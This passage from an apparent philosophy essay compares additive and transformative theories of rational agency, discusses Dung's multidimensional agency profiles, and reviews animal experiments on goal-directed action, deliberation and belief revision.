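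Even if his history is right in every detail, it wouldn't establish presupposition, because new traits evolve in creatures that already have many others, and they needn't depend on all of them. The ancestors of human beings had fur long before they had norms, but norms don't presuppose fur. A better test would compare lineages that separated early. If birds, mammals and octopuses had each acquired flexible goal pursuit before they could compare possible actions, the sequence would look less like an accident of one lineage. Even then, the evidence would concern only actual creatures, whereas the definition of presupposition also covers possible ones.

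### Does reason leave the lower capacities alone?

Creature construction and Tomasello's history can both suggest that each new capacity is added to the old ones, which continue much as before. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticised this assumption as it applies to reason. An additive theory holds that we can explain perception and desire without mentioning any capacity to reflect on reasons. It then adds rational thought as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates beliefs based on perception and actions based on desire. On a *transformative* theory, which Boyle prefers, perception and desire are themselves different in a rational animal.

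Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares the two views to two cupcakes. On the additive view, reason is chocolate frosting on a plain cupcake. On the transformative view, the chocolate is baked into the cake, so a full description of the cake must include the chocolate.

Boyle raised two problems for additive theories and modelled both on old objections to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. One objection to Descartes was that such different things could not affect each other. Boyle's *interaction problem* is about how reason could engage in the right way with perceptions and desires that are independent of it. For desire, the argument runs roughly as follows:

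1. On an additive theory, a person's desire is the same kind of state as it would be in a creature without reason.
2. Her reason is a separate capacity that monitors such states and regulates their effects.
3. When she acts rationally on a desire, what she wants must speak for the action from her point of view. It isn't enough that the desire pushes her and that nothing stops it.
4. If desires have no connection with reasons in themselves, the most reason can do is register the push and then block it or let it through.
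5. So an additive theory can't explain how a person acts rationally on a desire.

The same argument applies to perception. When the smoker sees a coffee cup, what she sees gives her a reason to believe that a cup is there. If perception merely triggered beliefs that reason could accept or cancel, it would not give her such a reason.

The fourth step is open to challenge. A thermometer has no connection with reasons in itself, but its reading can give a doctor a reason to prescribe something. An additive theorist could say that perception carries information in a form that both a dog and a rational thinker can use, and that reason lets the thinker use it in new ways. This reply helps careful additive theories more than cruder ones, because a theory that describes desires as blind pushes gives reason no information to work with.

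The doctor, however, reasons from a fact about the thermometer, which she could doubt without doubting her own judgement. The smoker simply sees a cup. She doesn't normally infer that it is there from the fact that her visual system indicates a cup and is usually accurate. So comparing perception to an instrument may explain how she gets information to reason from only by making her own perceptions seem foreign to her.

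This is close to the *unity problem*. Descartes also had to explain why a person is not lodged in her body like a sailor in a ship, who notices damage to the hull but doesn't feel it. Boyle asks what entitles a rational subject to think of the animal whose perceptions and desires she oversees as "I" and not as "it":

1. On an additive theory, the relation between a rational subject and her desires consists in monitoring and regulating them.
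2. Someone can monitor and regulate desires that aren't her own. A rider may know that her horse is thirsty and keep it away from a stream, but she would say that *it* is thirsty.
3. So monitoring and regulating a desire doesn't entitle anyone to call it hers.
4. Yet a rational subject is entitled to say "I am thirsty."
5. So an additive theory leaves out whatever entitles her to say this.

An additive theorist can answer that no rider exists. The same human being gets thirsty and can also think about her thirst, and "I" refers to her. It would be a mistake to treat her capacity to oversee desires as a second subject. Alfred Mele made a similar point when he objected to looking for a mental state that plays the agent's role.

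This answer deals with what "I" refers to, but Boyle also asks what entitles someone to use it. A thirsty woman knows that she is thirsty without first discovering that somebody is and then working out who. The additive theorist can say that her monitoring is connected to only one body, so she will hardly ever be wrong. A critic may reply that a rider who had only ever monitored one horse would also hardly ever be wrong about which horse was thirsty, and would still call it "it". The strength of this reply depends on whether entitlement to say "I" requires more than a reliable connection. The two problems are therefore most damaging to theories that place a rational supervisor over an animal, and less damaging to theories on which one subject gains a further capacity.

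### Would animals still perceive?

The transformative view has its own difficulty. If reason is part of what it is for a person to perceive, and dogs have no reason, then dogs can't do what a person does when she perceives. So it seems that either dogs don't perceive at all, or "perceive" means something different when applied to them. Neither conclusion is attractive, since a dog and its owner can see the same frisbee.

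The usual reply is that things can belong to the same genus without sharing a component. Red and blue are both colours in the same sense, but red isn't colour plus an ingredient that could be removed to leave plain colour. Similarly, human and canine perception may be two species of one genus without having a common part. Ward makes the same point with the cakes, which are both cupcakes although only one has chocolate all the way through.

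A description can fit two things without naming a part of each, as Aristotle's comparison with figures suggests. So a critic can't show that the genus is a shared component just by describing it without mentioning reason, for example as the ability to pick out features of one's surroundings and adjust one's behaviour to them.

It is harder to say how far the transformation extends. A person's pupils narrow in bright light, and there is little reason to think that learning to give reasons changed this. It is therefore implausible that reason transforms everything in a human being, and the transformative theorist needs a principle for deciding which human capacities it does transform. She could say that it transforms whatever a person can answer for when asked "Why?", which would include the smoker's lighting a cigarette but not the narrowing of her pupils.

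Roessler finds an additive element in Boyle's later view of reflection, one of the highest capacities, because a thinker's judging and her implicit awareness of her beliefs could be the same before and after she learns to reflect. A philosopher can therefore take a transformative view of perception and desire but an additive view of reflection, so we may have to choose between the two views separately for each capacity.

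### The fielder and the dog

Skilled action is a good test because people perform it quickly and without reflecting. A baseball outfielder has a few seconds to reach the place where a ball will land. As Ward explains, following Seville Chapman's 1968 analysis, he can get there by running so that the ball seems to move through his visual field at a constant rate. This is simpler than estimating the ball's speed and direction and then calculating its path.

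The mathematics is short if one ignores air resistance and the fielder's height. Suppose that the ball is flying straight towards him with horizontal speed *v* and will land after *T* seconds. At time *t*, its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing place is *v*(*T* − *t*). If he is already standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by the distance:

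½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*v*.

The factor *T* − *t* cancels, so the tangent grows steadily and he needs no estimate of when or where the ball will land. If he is too far back, the growth slows, and if he is too far forward, it speeds up. He only has to run in the direction that keeps the growth steady.

This method doesn't involve reasons, and a dog could use it to catch a frisbee. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such skills supported a picture of the mind as a building, in which the ways of coping we share with animals and infants are the ground floor beneath the "upper stories of the edifice of knowledge". John McDowell disagreed, and held that the perceptions and actions of mature human beings always involve conceptual capacities, including the capacity to state their reasons. Dreyfus thought this made skilled people sound far too intellectual.

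Ward classes Dreyfus's picture as additive and thinks it rests on a faulty inference. The fielder doesn't think about reasons while he runs, but it doesn't follow that his skill is independent of his ability to think about them. The distinction between having a capacity and exercising it supports Ward. The absent-minded driver, for example, could have said at once why he stopped at the red light.

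Ward's positive argument draws on research into how people develop within a culture. When a child learns a skill, other people name what she is responding to, correct her and argue with her about it. As a result, she can communicate and negotiate the meanings that guide her movements. If a coach tells a fielder that the boundary has moved, the fielder will treat the next ball differently, perhaps without further thought, whereas a dog would need some retraining.

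This is good evidence that skill and reason are closely connected in human beings, but weaker evidence that reason changes the nature of the skill. An additive theorist can say that the fielder's reasoning sets a new limit within which the old method for catching a ball operates. To rule this out, Ward would need a feature of the fielder's running that a dog's method combined with instructions from elsewhere could not explain. He could look for one in what the fielder sees, since the fielder may now see the ball as out of play as soon as it is hit.

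### What human and animal goal pursuit share

The two views disagree about the sense in which acting for a reason presupposes goal pursuit. On the additive view, humans and dogs have the same basic capacity to pursue goals, and humans also have reason. On the transformative view, human and animal goal pursuit belong to one genus but share no common component, so people do not act for reasons by using the capacity that dogs have.

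On the transformative view, the claim still holds in a slightly different form. Anything that can act for a reason must be able to pursue goals in some way, though not necessarily the way a dog does. One capacity only ever presupposed another in a general form, so it doesn't matter which kind of goal pursuit an agent has. The order is still strict, because dogs can pursue goals without being able to act for reasons as humans do.

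If learning to reason changed how a woman pursues goals, then her ability to reason partly explains the form of goal pursuit she now has, so that form can't be a wholly independent foundation for her reasoning. Goal pursuit in general still helps to explain acting for a reason, because acting for a reason is one way of pursuing an end. The climber whose nerves loosened his grip didn't let go for a reason, because he lacked the guidance that any form of goal pursuit must include. We can give this explanation without deciding between the two views.

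The rules for attributing capacities hardly change between the additive and transformative views, but the views differ over what scientists may infer from one species to another. If rats and humans share the same component, as the additive view holds, scientists can learn about part of a human being directly from an experiment on how rats pursue food, whereas if their capacities are only of the same general kind, the experiment suggests what to test for in people.

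Additive and transformative views also suggest different expectations about what happens when illness destroys a man's ability to reason. On a simple additive view, reason is a separate layer on top of the capacities he shares with animals, so he should go on pursuing goals as a healthy animal does. On a transformative view, reason has changed those capacities, so losing it should leave a damaged human capacity that may not resemble any healthy animal's. Such cases would not be decisive, because an illness can also damage the lower capacities directly.

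### Profiles instead of ranks

Additive and transformative theories both assume that agents can be ranked in a single series. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung drops that assumption. He describes an agent by its position on five dimensions, much as Jonathan Birch and colleagues had done for animal consciousness, and calls the result its agency profile. He designed the account mainly for artificial systems, but it is general enough to cover any agent.

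Dung uses "autonomy" to mean functioning without intentional outside intervention and learning instead of relying on what a designer or evolution supplied, rather than self-government. By "intentionality" he means acting for reasons. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether less would be enough. His intentionality dimension therefore includes much of what the hierarchy separates into acting for a reason and reflection.

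The scores below describe two invented creatures on a scale from 0 to 4. The wanderer looks after itself, learns where food is and rarely thinks more than a few minutes ahead. The counsellor does nothing until someone asks it a question. It then works out plans covering many years and examines the reasons behind them, but relies on others to carry them out.

| Dimension in Dung's account | What raises the score | Wanderer | Counsellor |
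|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states, and choosing actions by the expected value of their outcomes | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | Starting activity without a prompt, and learning about the world | 4 | 1 |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help from others | 4 | 1 |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | 1 | 4 |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and assessing one's reasons | 1 | 3 |

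On Dung's account, one system has higher agency than another, without qualification, if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither the wanderer nor the counsellor is higher than the other in this sense. The wanderer leads 13 to 12 if the scores are simply added, but the counsellor leads 16 to 14 if planning counts twice. Unless something justifies one set of weights, there is no answer to which is the higher agent. A third creature that scored 4 on both autonomy and efficacy and matched the counsellor on everything else would be higher than both.

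Such clear results would be rare if the dimensions were unrelated. If scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two creatures scored higher on all five dimensions would be 2 × (½)⁵, or one in sixteen. In practice the scores are likely to be correlated, which makes agents easier to compare. Dung, for instance, expects the ability to plan over long periods to correlate with general intelligence.

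He defends the choice of dimensions as useful because they describe differences in detail, are open to empirical study, and had already been connected with agency by earlier theories. He leaves open whether an account with these merits captures the nature of agency or is just a good tool. If it is only a tool, someone with a different purpose could reasonably choose other dimensions. A philosopher interested in responsibility, for example, might add self-government or score beliefs and reflection separately. Dividing a dimension this way can make two previously comparable agents incomparable, so the lack of a ranking may partly reflect how finely someone chooses to describe them.

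Dung still holds that each of the other four dimensions presupposes a minimal degree of goal-directedness. Long-term planning and acting for reasons both require goals. He admits that a robot that chose its movements entirely at random might strictly count as acting without outside intervention and affecting the world. But he thinks that its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, and that real independence arguably requires goals of one's own. The argument is stronger for planning and intentionality than for autonomy and efficacy, because a plan without a goal makes no sense, whereas excluding the random robot looks more like a decision about how to use the words "autonomy" and "efficacy".

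Dung argues that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, since a system could score high on any combination of them and low on the rest. This seems right for efficacy and planning. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may plan years ahead and still be unable to affect much without help. But a low score need not be zero, so it doesn't show that a creature could do without that dimension altogether. Perhaps anyone who can assess her reasons must have at least some learned grasp of how to achieve later ends.

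A ladder and a set of independent dimensions are therefore two extremes. If no capacity depended on another, every combination of scores would be possible. Each dependency rules some combinations out. For example, something that scores zero for goal-directedness cannot score above zero on any other dimension. If every capacity required the one before it, agents would differ only in how far up the series they had come and how well they did at each stage. The earlier comparisons of the five kinds of action ruled out some combinations but allowed several branches, so the hierarchy falls between the two extremes.

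### Agents for different ways of life

Someone could accept Dung's profiles and still think that one combination of scores is the ideal that agents develop towards. Elijah Millgram is sceptical of such ideals. Philosophers have held that a full agent doesn't work at cross-purposes with herself, that she carries out her decisions, that she judges from a single point of view, that she endorses her motives, or that policies settle how she weighs competing reasons. Millgram finds behind all these theories the same picture of a creature that has integrated its goals and judgements into one consistent pattern.

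Whether integration is a good design depends on the life a creature has to lead. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Millgram describes human beings as serial specialists, able to enter one niche after another and learn the standards of each. Suppose a trial lawyer retrains as a hospice nurse. In court she had a firm policy of looking for the weak point in whatever anyone told her. With a frightened patient that policy would be useless or harmful, and she does well to drop it, along with much of what she used to count as a reason. Bratman's theory can describe her as governing herself in each career, but it treats the lack of connection between them as a shortcoming in her self-government over time. Yet being able to leave old standards behind may be a strength in a creature that has to move between specialisms.

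Millgram therefore favours studying kinds of agency one at a time, asking what problems each has to solve and what ways of controlling action would solve them. Creature construction suits this approach. If Bratman's forager had lived where the food supply changed completely every few months, its designer might have given it the ability to start again before giving it any settled policies.

A piecemeal approach can still discover dependencies that hold for every kind of agent. In any environment, an agent must be able to respond to considerations in order to weigh them. The lawyer who becomes a nurse has changed many of her reasons and policies, but she must be able to act for a reason to have a policy in either job. Millgram's doubts have more force against accounts of autonomy that require unity, because the unity they describe may suit only some lives.

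## What the ordering implies for animals

A dog that brings its lead to its owner may want a walk and expect the lead to get it one. Or it may fetch the lead out of habit when it sees its owner's coat, whether or not it wants to go out. An onlooker would see the same thing in both cases. Evidence for a capacity has to be behaviour that a creature with only simpler capacities would not produce, and finding such behaviour usually takes an experiment.

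Purposive behaviour is the easiest of the capacities to establish. Researchers can put an obstacle in an animal's way to see whether it adjusts, then interfere with what it senses to see whether the adjustments stop. Dung beetles pass both tests, but this does not suggest that a beetle has a reason for rolling its ball.

### Two criteria for acting for a reason

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a more demanding test in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They asked when we are entitled to explain an animal's behaviour by a belief and a desire, as the standard theory explains human action, and gave two criteria:

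1. The act must depend on the animal's knowledge that it brings about a certain outcome. This is the instrumental criterion.
2. The act must depend on the present value of that outcome to the animal. This is the goal criterion.

A dog that met the first condition would stop fetching its lead if fetching it began to make its owner stay at home, and one that met the second would not fetch it when it was too tired to want a walk.

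The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that these criteria neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied that behaviour in natural surroundings provides the least useful evidence. Natural selection fits behaviour to an animal's usual circumstances, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs will look rational there. Explanations with and without beliefs make different predictions only when acts stop having their usual results.

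One example is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and so pecks at the signal. The experimenter then makes any peck cancel the food, and the pigeon eventually stops pecking. Because it has stopped, food follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal might go on believing that approaching food works if approach succeeded now and then. But the pigeon resumes pecking after food arrives without a peck. If it pecked because it believed pecking produced food, that experience should have made it less likely to peck.

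Rats do better on tests of the instrumental criterion. In *contingency degradation*, a milder version of the pigeon's test, the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that an animal that has learned to press a lever for food then becomes less likely to press it.

### The devaluation experiment

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested whether rats meet the goal criterion. The details of the procedure below come partly from two later accounts, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) and *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006).

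1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever they did. Each rat earned 50 pellets with one press each, and then 50 more at an average of nine presses each, which makes about 500 presses.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they had eaten one kind of pellet, until they would no longer eat it. For the experimental group, this was the kind they had worked for. For the control group, it was the kind that had come free.
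3. The lever came back, but pressing it now produced nothing.
4. Finally, pressing produced pellets again, which let the experimenters check that the two groups' aversions were equally strong.

In the third stage, the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they had earned pressed less than the control group. Adams and Dickinson found this both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session.

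Each part of the design excludes a simpler explanation. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't account for the difference between them. The lever was absent when the rats fell ill, so they couldn't have connected pressing with nausea. Because no pellets came during the third-stage test, the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something disgusting. They must have combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting.

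Unlike O'Brien's imaginary bee, the rat seems to have a belief and a separate desire, because the experimenters could change what it wanted without changing what it knew about the lever. Perez and Dickinson describe a later experiment in which rats learned to press two levers for different foods. When one food lost its value, the rats pressed the corresponding lever less, so the effect depended on which food the rat expected from which lever. This makes it harder to argue that, in the first experiment, the lever merely brought pellets to mind and the resulting disgust dampened whatever the rat was doing.

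The rat therefore meets the least demanding account of acting for a reason, on which a belief and a desire cause the act without a breakdown in the process. The experiment doesn't test whether the rat judges that its disgust justifies leaving the lever alone, so it won't persuade someone who requires that judgement. Velleman's intermediate account, on which the agent responds *as if* a consideration justified the act, fits the result fairly well if we set aside his view that agents want to understand themselves.

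### Why overtrained rats go on pressing

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, at one press per pellet. Both groups then learned to avoid the pellets and were tested with a lever that no longer delivered them. The 100-pellet rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but the 500-pellet rats pressed just as often. The 500-pellet rats cut down once the lever delivered pellets again, which shows that they had an aversion to the pellets even though it had not affected their pressing earlier.

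Researchers often explain this by two ways of assigning a value to an act. An animal can *store* a value for pressing, and adjust it only when a press turns out better or worse than the stored value. If *Q* is the stored value, *r* the value of what a press produces and *α* the speed of learning, then after each press

new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*).

Or the animal can *compute* a value when it needs one, by working out what pressing is likely to produce and how good that would be now:

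value of pressing = sum of (probability of each outcome × its present value).

To see the difference, suppose that every press produces a pellet worth 1 before the illness and −1 after it, and that *α* is 0.2.

| Moment | Stored value of pressing | Computed value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After long training | 1 | 1 |
| After the pellets become disgusting | 1 | −1 |
| After one press that delivers a disgusting pellet | 0.6 | −1 |
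| After four such presses | −0.18 | −1 |

The illness doesn't change the stored value because it happened away from the lever. When pressing produces nothing, the stored value falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and so on, but it falls just as fast in a rat that still likes the pellets. A rat that relies on stored values will therefore press as much as the control group, as Adams's overtrained rats did.

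It is less clear why long training should move a rat from computed to stored values. Repetition alone doesn't fully explain it. In another of Adams's experiments, rats pressed as many times as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. They still took account of the pellets' value if they had trained over two days, but not if they had trained over ten.

Dickinson's explanation is that a rat's knowledge of what pressing does depends on noticing that more pressing brings more food. This is easier to notice on some reward schedules than on others. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet. If that chance is one in ten, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute gets 4 pellets a minute instead of 2. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for the rate of reward on such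 a schedule, *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *B* is the rate of pressing, *t* the interval and *a* a constant. If *t* is one minute and *a* is 1, the same increase in pressing raises the rate of reward only from 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute. As this explanation predicts, rats trained on interval schedules became insensitive to the pellets' value sooner than rats trained on ratio schedules, even when a press was equally likely to produce a pellet on both.

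A well-practised rat is in a similar position, because it presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what a different rate would bring. Nelson's own experiments support this. When he changed the schedule or the size of the reward after long training, the rats took account of the food's value again. But not every study has found that overtraining produces habits. In experiments by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, rats that had learned several responses for several rewards stayed sensitive to the rewards' value even after extended practice.

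A rat that has formed a habit may still keep what it learned earlier. Nelson describes a study by Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross, who switched off a region at the front of the brain in overtrained rats and found that the rats' pressing depended on the food's value again. Overtraining had apparently suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. So an overtrained rat has the capacity to act on an outcome's value but isn't exercising it, like the smoker who reaches for her packet without noticing.

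A failed devaluation test can also mislead in other ways. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained to work for sugar water while hungry change their behaviour when they become thirsty instead, but only if they have already tasted the sugar water while thirsty. An experimenter who left out that step would wrongly conclude that the rats didn't act on their desires. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem for experiments on people. Participants learned which abstract pictures led to which rewards, and then read that a crisis had struck and that acquiring gold would now cost them money. The study concludes that if such a procedure doesn't make the reward bad enough, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

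### Mice, mealworms and bumblebees

Recent experiments have extended these tests beyond rats. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with their heads held still pressed a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before one test they spent 45 minutes drinking the flavour they had worked for, and before another they drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, although they drank similar amounts both times. The result confirms the earlier ones without making the animals ill.

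Even an insect larva may meet the goal criterion. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, trained 27 mealworms in a Y-shaped maze with a slice of apple at the end of one branch. All 27 learned to choose that branch on at least four trials out of five, and 20 still did so the next day. Ten of these then encountered a drop of lemon just after eating apple in a separate dish, while the other ten encountered it after eating wheat bran. On the first trial back in the maze, which now held no food, none of the first group entered the apple branch, while all of the second group did. Over the whole test, the two groups entered that branch on an average of about 15% and 58% of trials, respectively.

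The difference is large for a small sample, but the experiment doesn't test the instrumental criterion. A mealworm could be drawn to places that signal apple, as the pigeon was drawn to its signal, and lose interest in them when apple becomes unpleasant. Dissegna and colleagues argue that the two branches looked identical, so neither could become attractive in itself. But one was on the left and the other on the right, and a mealworm that couldn't use this difference could not have learned the task. It would help to know whether mealworms stop entering the branch when entering it makes the apple disappear.

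The other criterion remains untested in bumblebees. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) describes an experiment by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues. According to KION, bees that had done two simpler tasks, one of which involved pushing a ball off a flower, then used a ball as a ladder to reach a blue flower. They did this even when they couldn't see the flower from where the ball started, so they probably weren't just pushing the ball towards something blue. Combining earlier lessons to solve a new problem suggests some grasp of what moving the ball would achieve. But the researchers didn't test whether the bees would leave the ball alone once the flower was worthless.

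### Pausing at a choice point

A rat can compute the value of pressing a lever without comparing pressing with anything else, so even clearly meeting both criteria isn't evidence of deliberation. Rats in mazes provide better evidence. At a junction, a rat sometimes stops and looks one way and then the other before moving on. Psychologists noticed this in the 1930s and named it *vicarious trial and error* because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths without taking them.

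Adam Johnson and David Redish studied brain activity during these pauses in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (2007). They recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers can usually tell where the rat is from which cells are active. But when a rat paused at a junction, cells for places further along the maze fired in order, first down one path and then the other, although the rat had not moved. This activity ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, so it probably wasn't a replay of the route the rat had just taken.

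In a review of this research, *Vicarious Trial and Error* (2016), Redish interprets the pauses as deliberation. On his account, the rat imagines where each path leads, evaluates what it would find there and then chooses. Rats pause often while they are still working out what to do, and less often as their route becomes routine. This matches the overtrained rats, whose behaviour also came to depend less on predicted outcomes.

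However, the nurse's brain also selects her footholds on a rocky path without her deliberating about them. The activity of place cells might likewise be a computation that happens in the rat but isn't something the rat does. Finding a computation doesn't rule out deliberation either, since neurons also fire in order when the nurse imagines a week in her new job. The recordings can't show whether the rat is deliberating without evidence about the part the whole animal plays.

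Some of that evidence favours the rat. It stops, turns its head and delays getting its food, mostly when the choice is still open. None of this happens when a foot is placed on a path. But the experiments show no sign that the rat *directs* the process, as the nurse can when she goes back to the salary figures. If rats that knew less about one path spent longer on it during the pause, and chose better as a result, it would be more natural to say that they were trying to settle a question.

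Deliberation as defined here also involves considerations for and against the options, and choosing between two paths that differ only in whether they lead to food hardly requires any. A task that Adam Steiner and Redish reported in 2014 comes closer to requiring them. Rats ran round a loop with four feeding places, each offering a different flavour, and a tone at each place signalled how long the wait would be. The rats accepted longer waits for flavours they preferred. They were trading waiting time against flavour, but they could have done so using a single stored or computed value for each offer. The evidence that rats weigh one consideration against another is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they compare possible outcomes, which is fairly good.

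### Monkeys that decline a test

Robert Hampton's *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001) describes an experiment in which two monkeys could decline a memory test. A monkey first saw a picture on a screen. After a delay, in which it might have forgotten the picture, it could choose whether to take the test, which was to pick out that picture from a set of four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. On about a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

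An invented example shows why the compulsory tests matter. A monkey remembers the picture clearly on half the trials and answers 90% of them correctly. On the other half it has forgotten the picture and guesses, getting 25% right. It will average 57.5% on compulsory tests. If it declines tests at random, it will also average 57.5% on the tests it chooses, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will average 90% on those tests.

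Hampton found that both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on compulsory ones. They also declined the test more often when he showed them no picture at the start. They had to decide before they saw the four pictures, so they couldn't have been reacting to how difficult the test looked.

Hampton concluded that the monkeys knew whether they remembered. Peter Carruthers and other critics have argued that animals can pass tests like this without thinking about their own minds. A monkey only needs to have learned to take the test when its memory is strong. Its choice then depends on the state of its memory, but the monkey need not represent that state *as* a memory, just as a hungry animal's behaviour depends on its blood sugar without the animal thinking about blood sugar. The objection leaves open the possibility that the monkeys did think about their own memories, but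 it shows that the experiment can't establish whether they did.

Even on Hampton's reading, the monkeys were monitoring a memory and not assessing a motive, so the result isn't evidence of reflection.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The best recent evidence that animals assess anything comes from chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues hid food in one of two boxes and gave sanctuary chimpanzees in Uganda a clue to where it was. The chimpanzees chose a box, got a second clue that pointed to the other one, and could then change their choice. The clues ranged from strong ones, such as a view of the food through a window, to weaker ones, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

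Chimpanzees that had started with the weak clue tended to switch when the strong one contradicted it, while those that had started with the strong clue tended to stay with their first choice. If they had simply followed the latest clue, both would have switched, and if they had simply stuck with their first choice, neither would have.

Later experiments in the series tested whether the chimpanzees kept track of what supported each choice. In one, new information undermined an earlier clue without pointing to either box. For example, the rattling turned out to come from a stone, or the food behind the window turned out to be only a picture. The chimpanzees then gave the discredited clue less weight. Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that they evaluate conflicting evidence reflectively.

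A chimpanzee could also do this by thinking only about boxes, food and stones. Suppose that at first the food is equally likely to be in either box, and that a shaken box rattles nine times out of ten if it contains food and once in ten if it doesn't. After a rattle, the probability that this box has the food is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the box also contains a stone, it will rattle whether or not it contains food. The likelihood of a rattle is then 1 in both cases, so the probability of food returns to 0.5. An animal making this calculation must understand what causes noises, but it need not think about beliefs or evidence as such, or have the thought "my reason was a bad one".

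The study is nevertheless relevant to acting for a reason. A chimpanzee that gives up its choice when it learns about the stone was relying on the rattle *as a sign of food*. This is closer to acting in the light of a consideration than anything in the evidence from the devaluation experiment. The study also makes Davidson's link between changing one's mind and having language harder to maintain. It is somewhat relevant to deliberation too, since the chimpanzees seem to weigh a stronger clue against a weaker one. But both clues concern where the food is, and an animal that can weigh evidence about a fact may still be unable to weigh reasons for wanting different things.

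### Would self-control be evidence of autonomy?

Nobody has devised an accepted test of autonomy in animals, but some animals behave rather like a smoker who gives her cigarettes to a friend. In 1972, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain at once and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons nearly always took the smaller reward. But when they could commit themselves to the larger reward well in advance, they often did.

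A pigeon doesn't need a view about its own impatience to behave like this. Suppose the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. At the moment of choice, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 4/5, or 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward is worth 2/11, or about 0.18, and the large one 4/15, or about 0.27. The pigeon takes whichever is worth more at the time, and nothing in the calculation represents one of its desires as something to resist. Its behaviour would be evidence of a second-order volition only if it depended on a desire being *unwelcome* to the pigeon, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would establish that in a creature that can't talk.

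### What a missing capacity rules out

The evidence is therefore strongest for the lower capacities and weaker for the higher ones. One common mistake is to take evidence for a lower capacity as evidence for a higher one. Dissegna and colleagues do this when they write that their mealworms are capable of "evaluating different options, weighing costs and benefits". At most, the mealworms took account of the changed value of one food.

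The opposite mistake is to argue that an animal lacks a lower capacity because it lacks a higher one. If reflection requires the ability to act for a reason but not the reverse, an animal's inability to reflect tells us nothing about whether it acts for reasons. Yet several familiar arguments against animal agency have roughly this form:

- Animals can't choose their values or decide what kind of life to lead, so they have no free will, and so they don't really act. In the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Helen Steward accepts that no other animal leads a life that would make sense of such choices. She rejects the conclusion, because a dog can still settle whether to run after a stick.
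- Animals can't justify what they do and we don't hold them responsible for it, so they act only from instinct. This overlooks everything between reflexes and responsibility. Frankfurt's wanton addict takes no view of his own motives, yet he finds a dealer and pays him for a reason.
- Animals are creatures of habit. Many are, a good deal of the time, but an overtrained rat shows that a creature can act out of habit and keep the capacity to act on what it values.

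The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* distinguishes Descartes' argument from language from his argument from action. According to the second, animals do some things better than we do but fail at many others, whereas reason would help them in every kind of situation. He concluded that their behaviour comes from the arrangement of their organs. Steward recalls that Descartes was impressed by a statue of Neptune that threatened visitors with a trident when they stepped on a hidden button. But reason that works in every situation is a more advanced capacity than reason that works in a few, and Hurley's "islands of practical rationality" require only the latter. A rat may fail outside its island and still differ from the statue, which would keep raising its trident even if no one gained anything by it.

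Davidson's argument from language doesn't make this mistake, because it concerns what having any beliefs at all requires.

### Does agency give animals rights?

Many people think that agency makes human lives especially valuable and entitles people to run their own lives. If so, evidence that animals act for reasons may have moral consequences. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, describes two recent attempts to work out what these are. In one, Jeff Sebo argued in 2017 that many animals can act intentionally and that, given certain assumptions about interests and rights, they have rights to life, liberty and property. He thinks that insofar as humans express the same kind of agency as these animals, they have the same kind of moral status. People often act without reflecting, and we don't think they lose their rights when they do.

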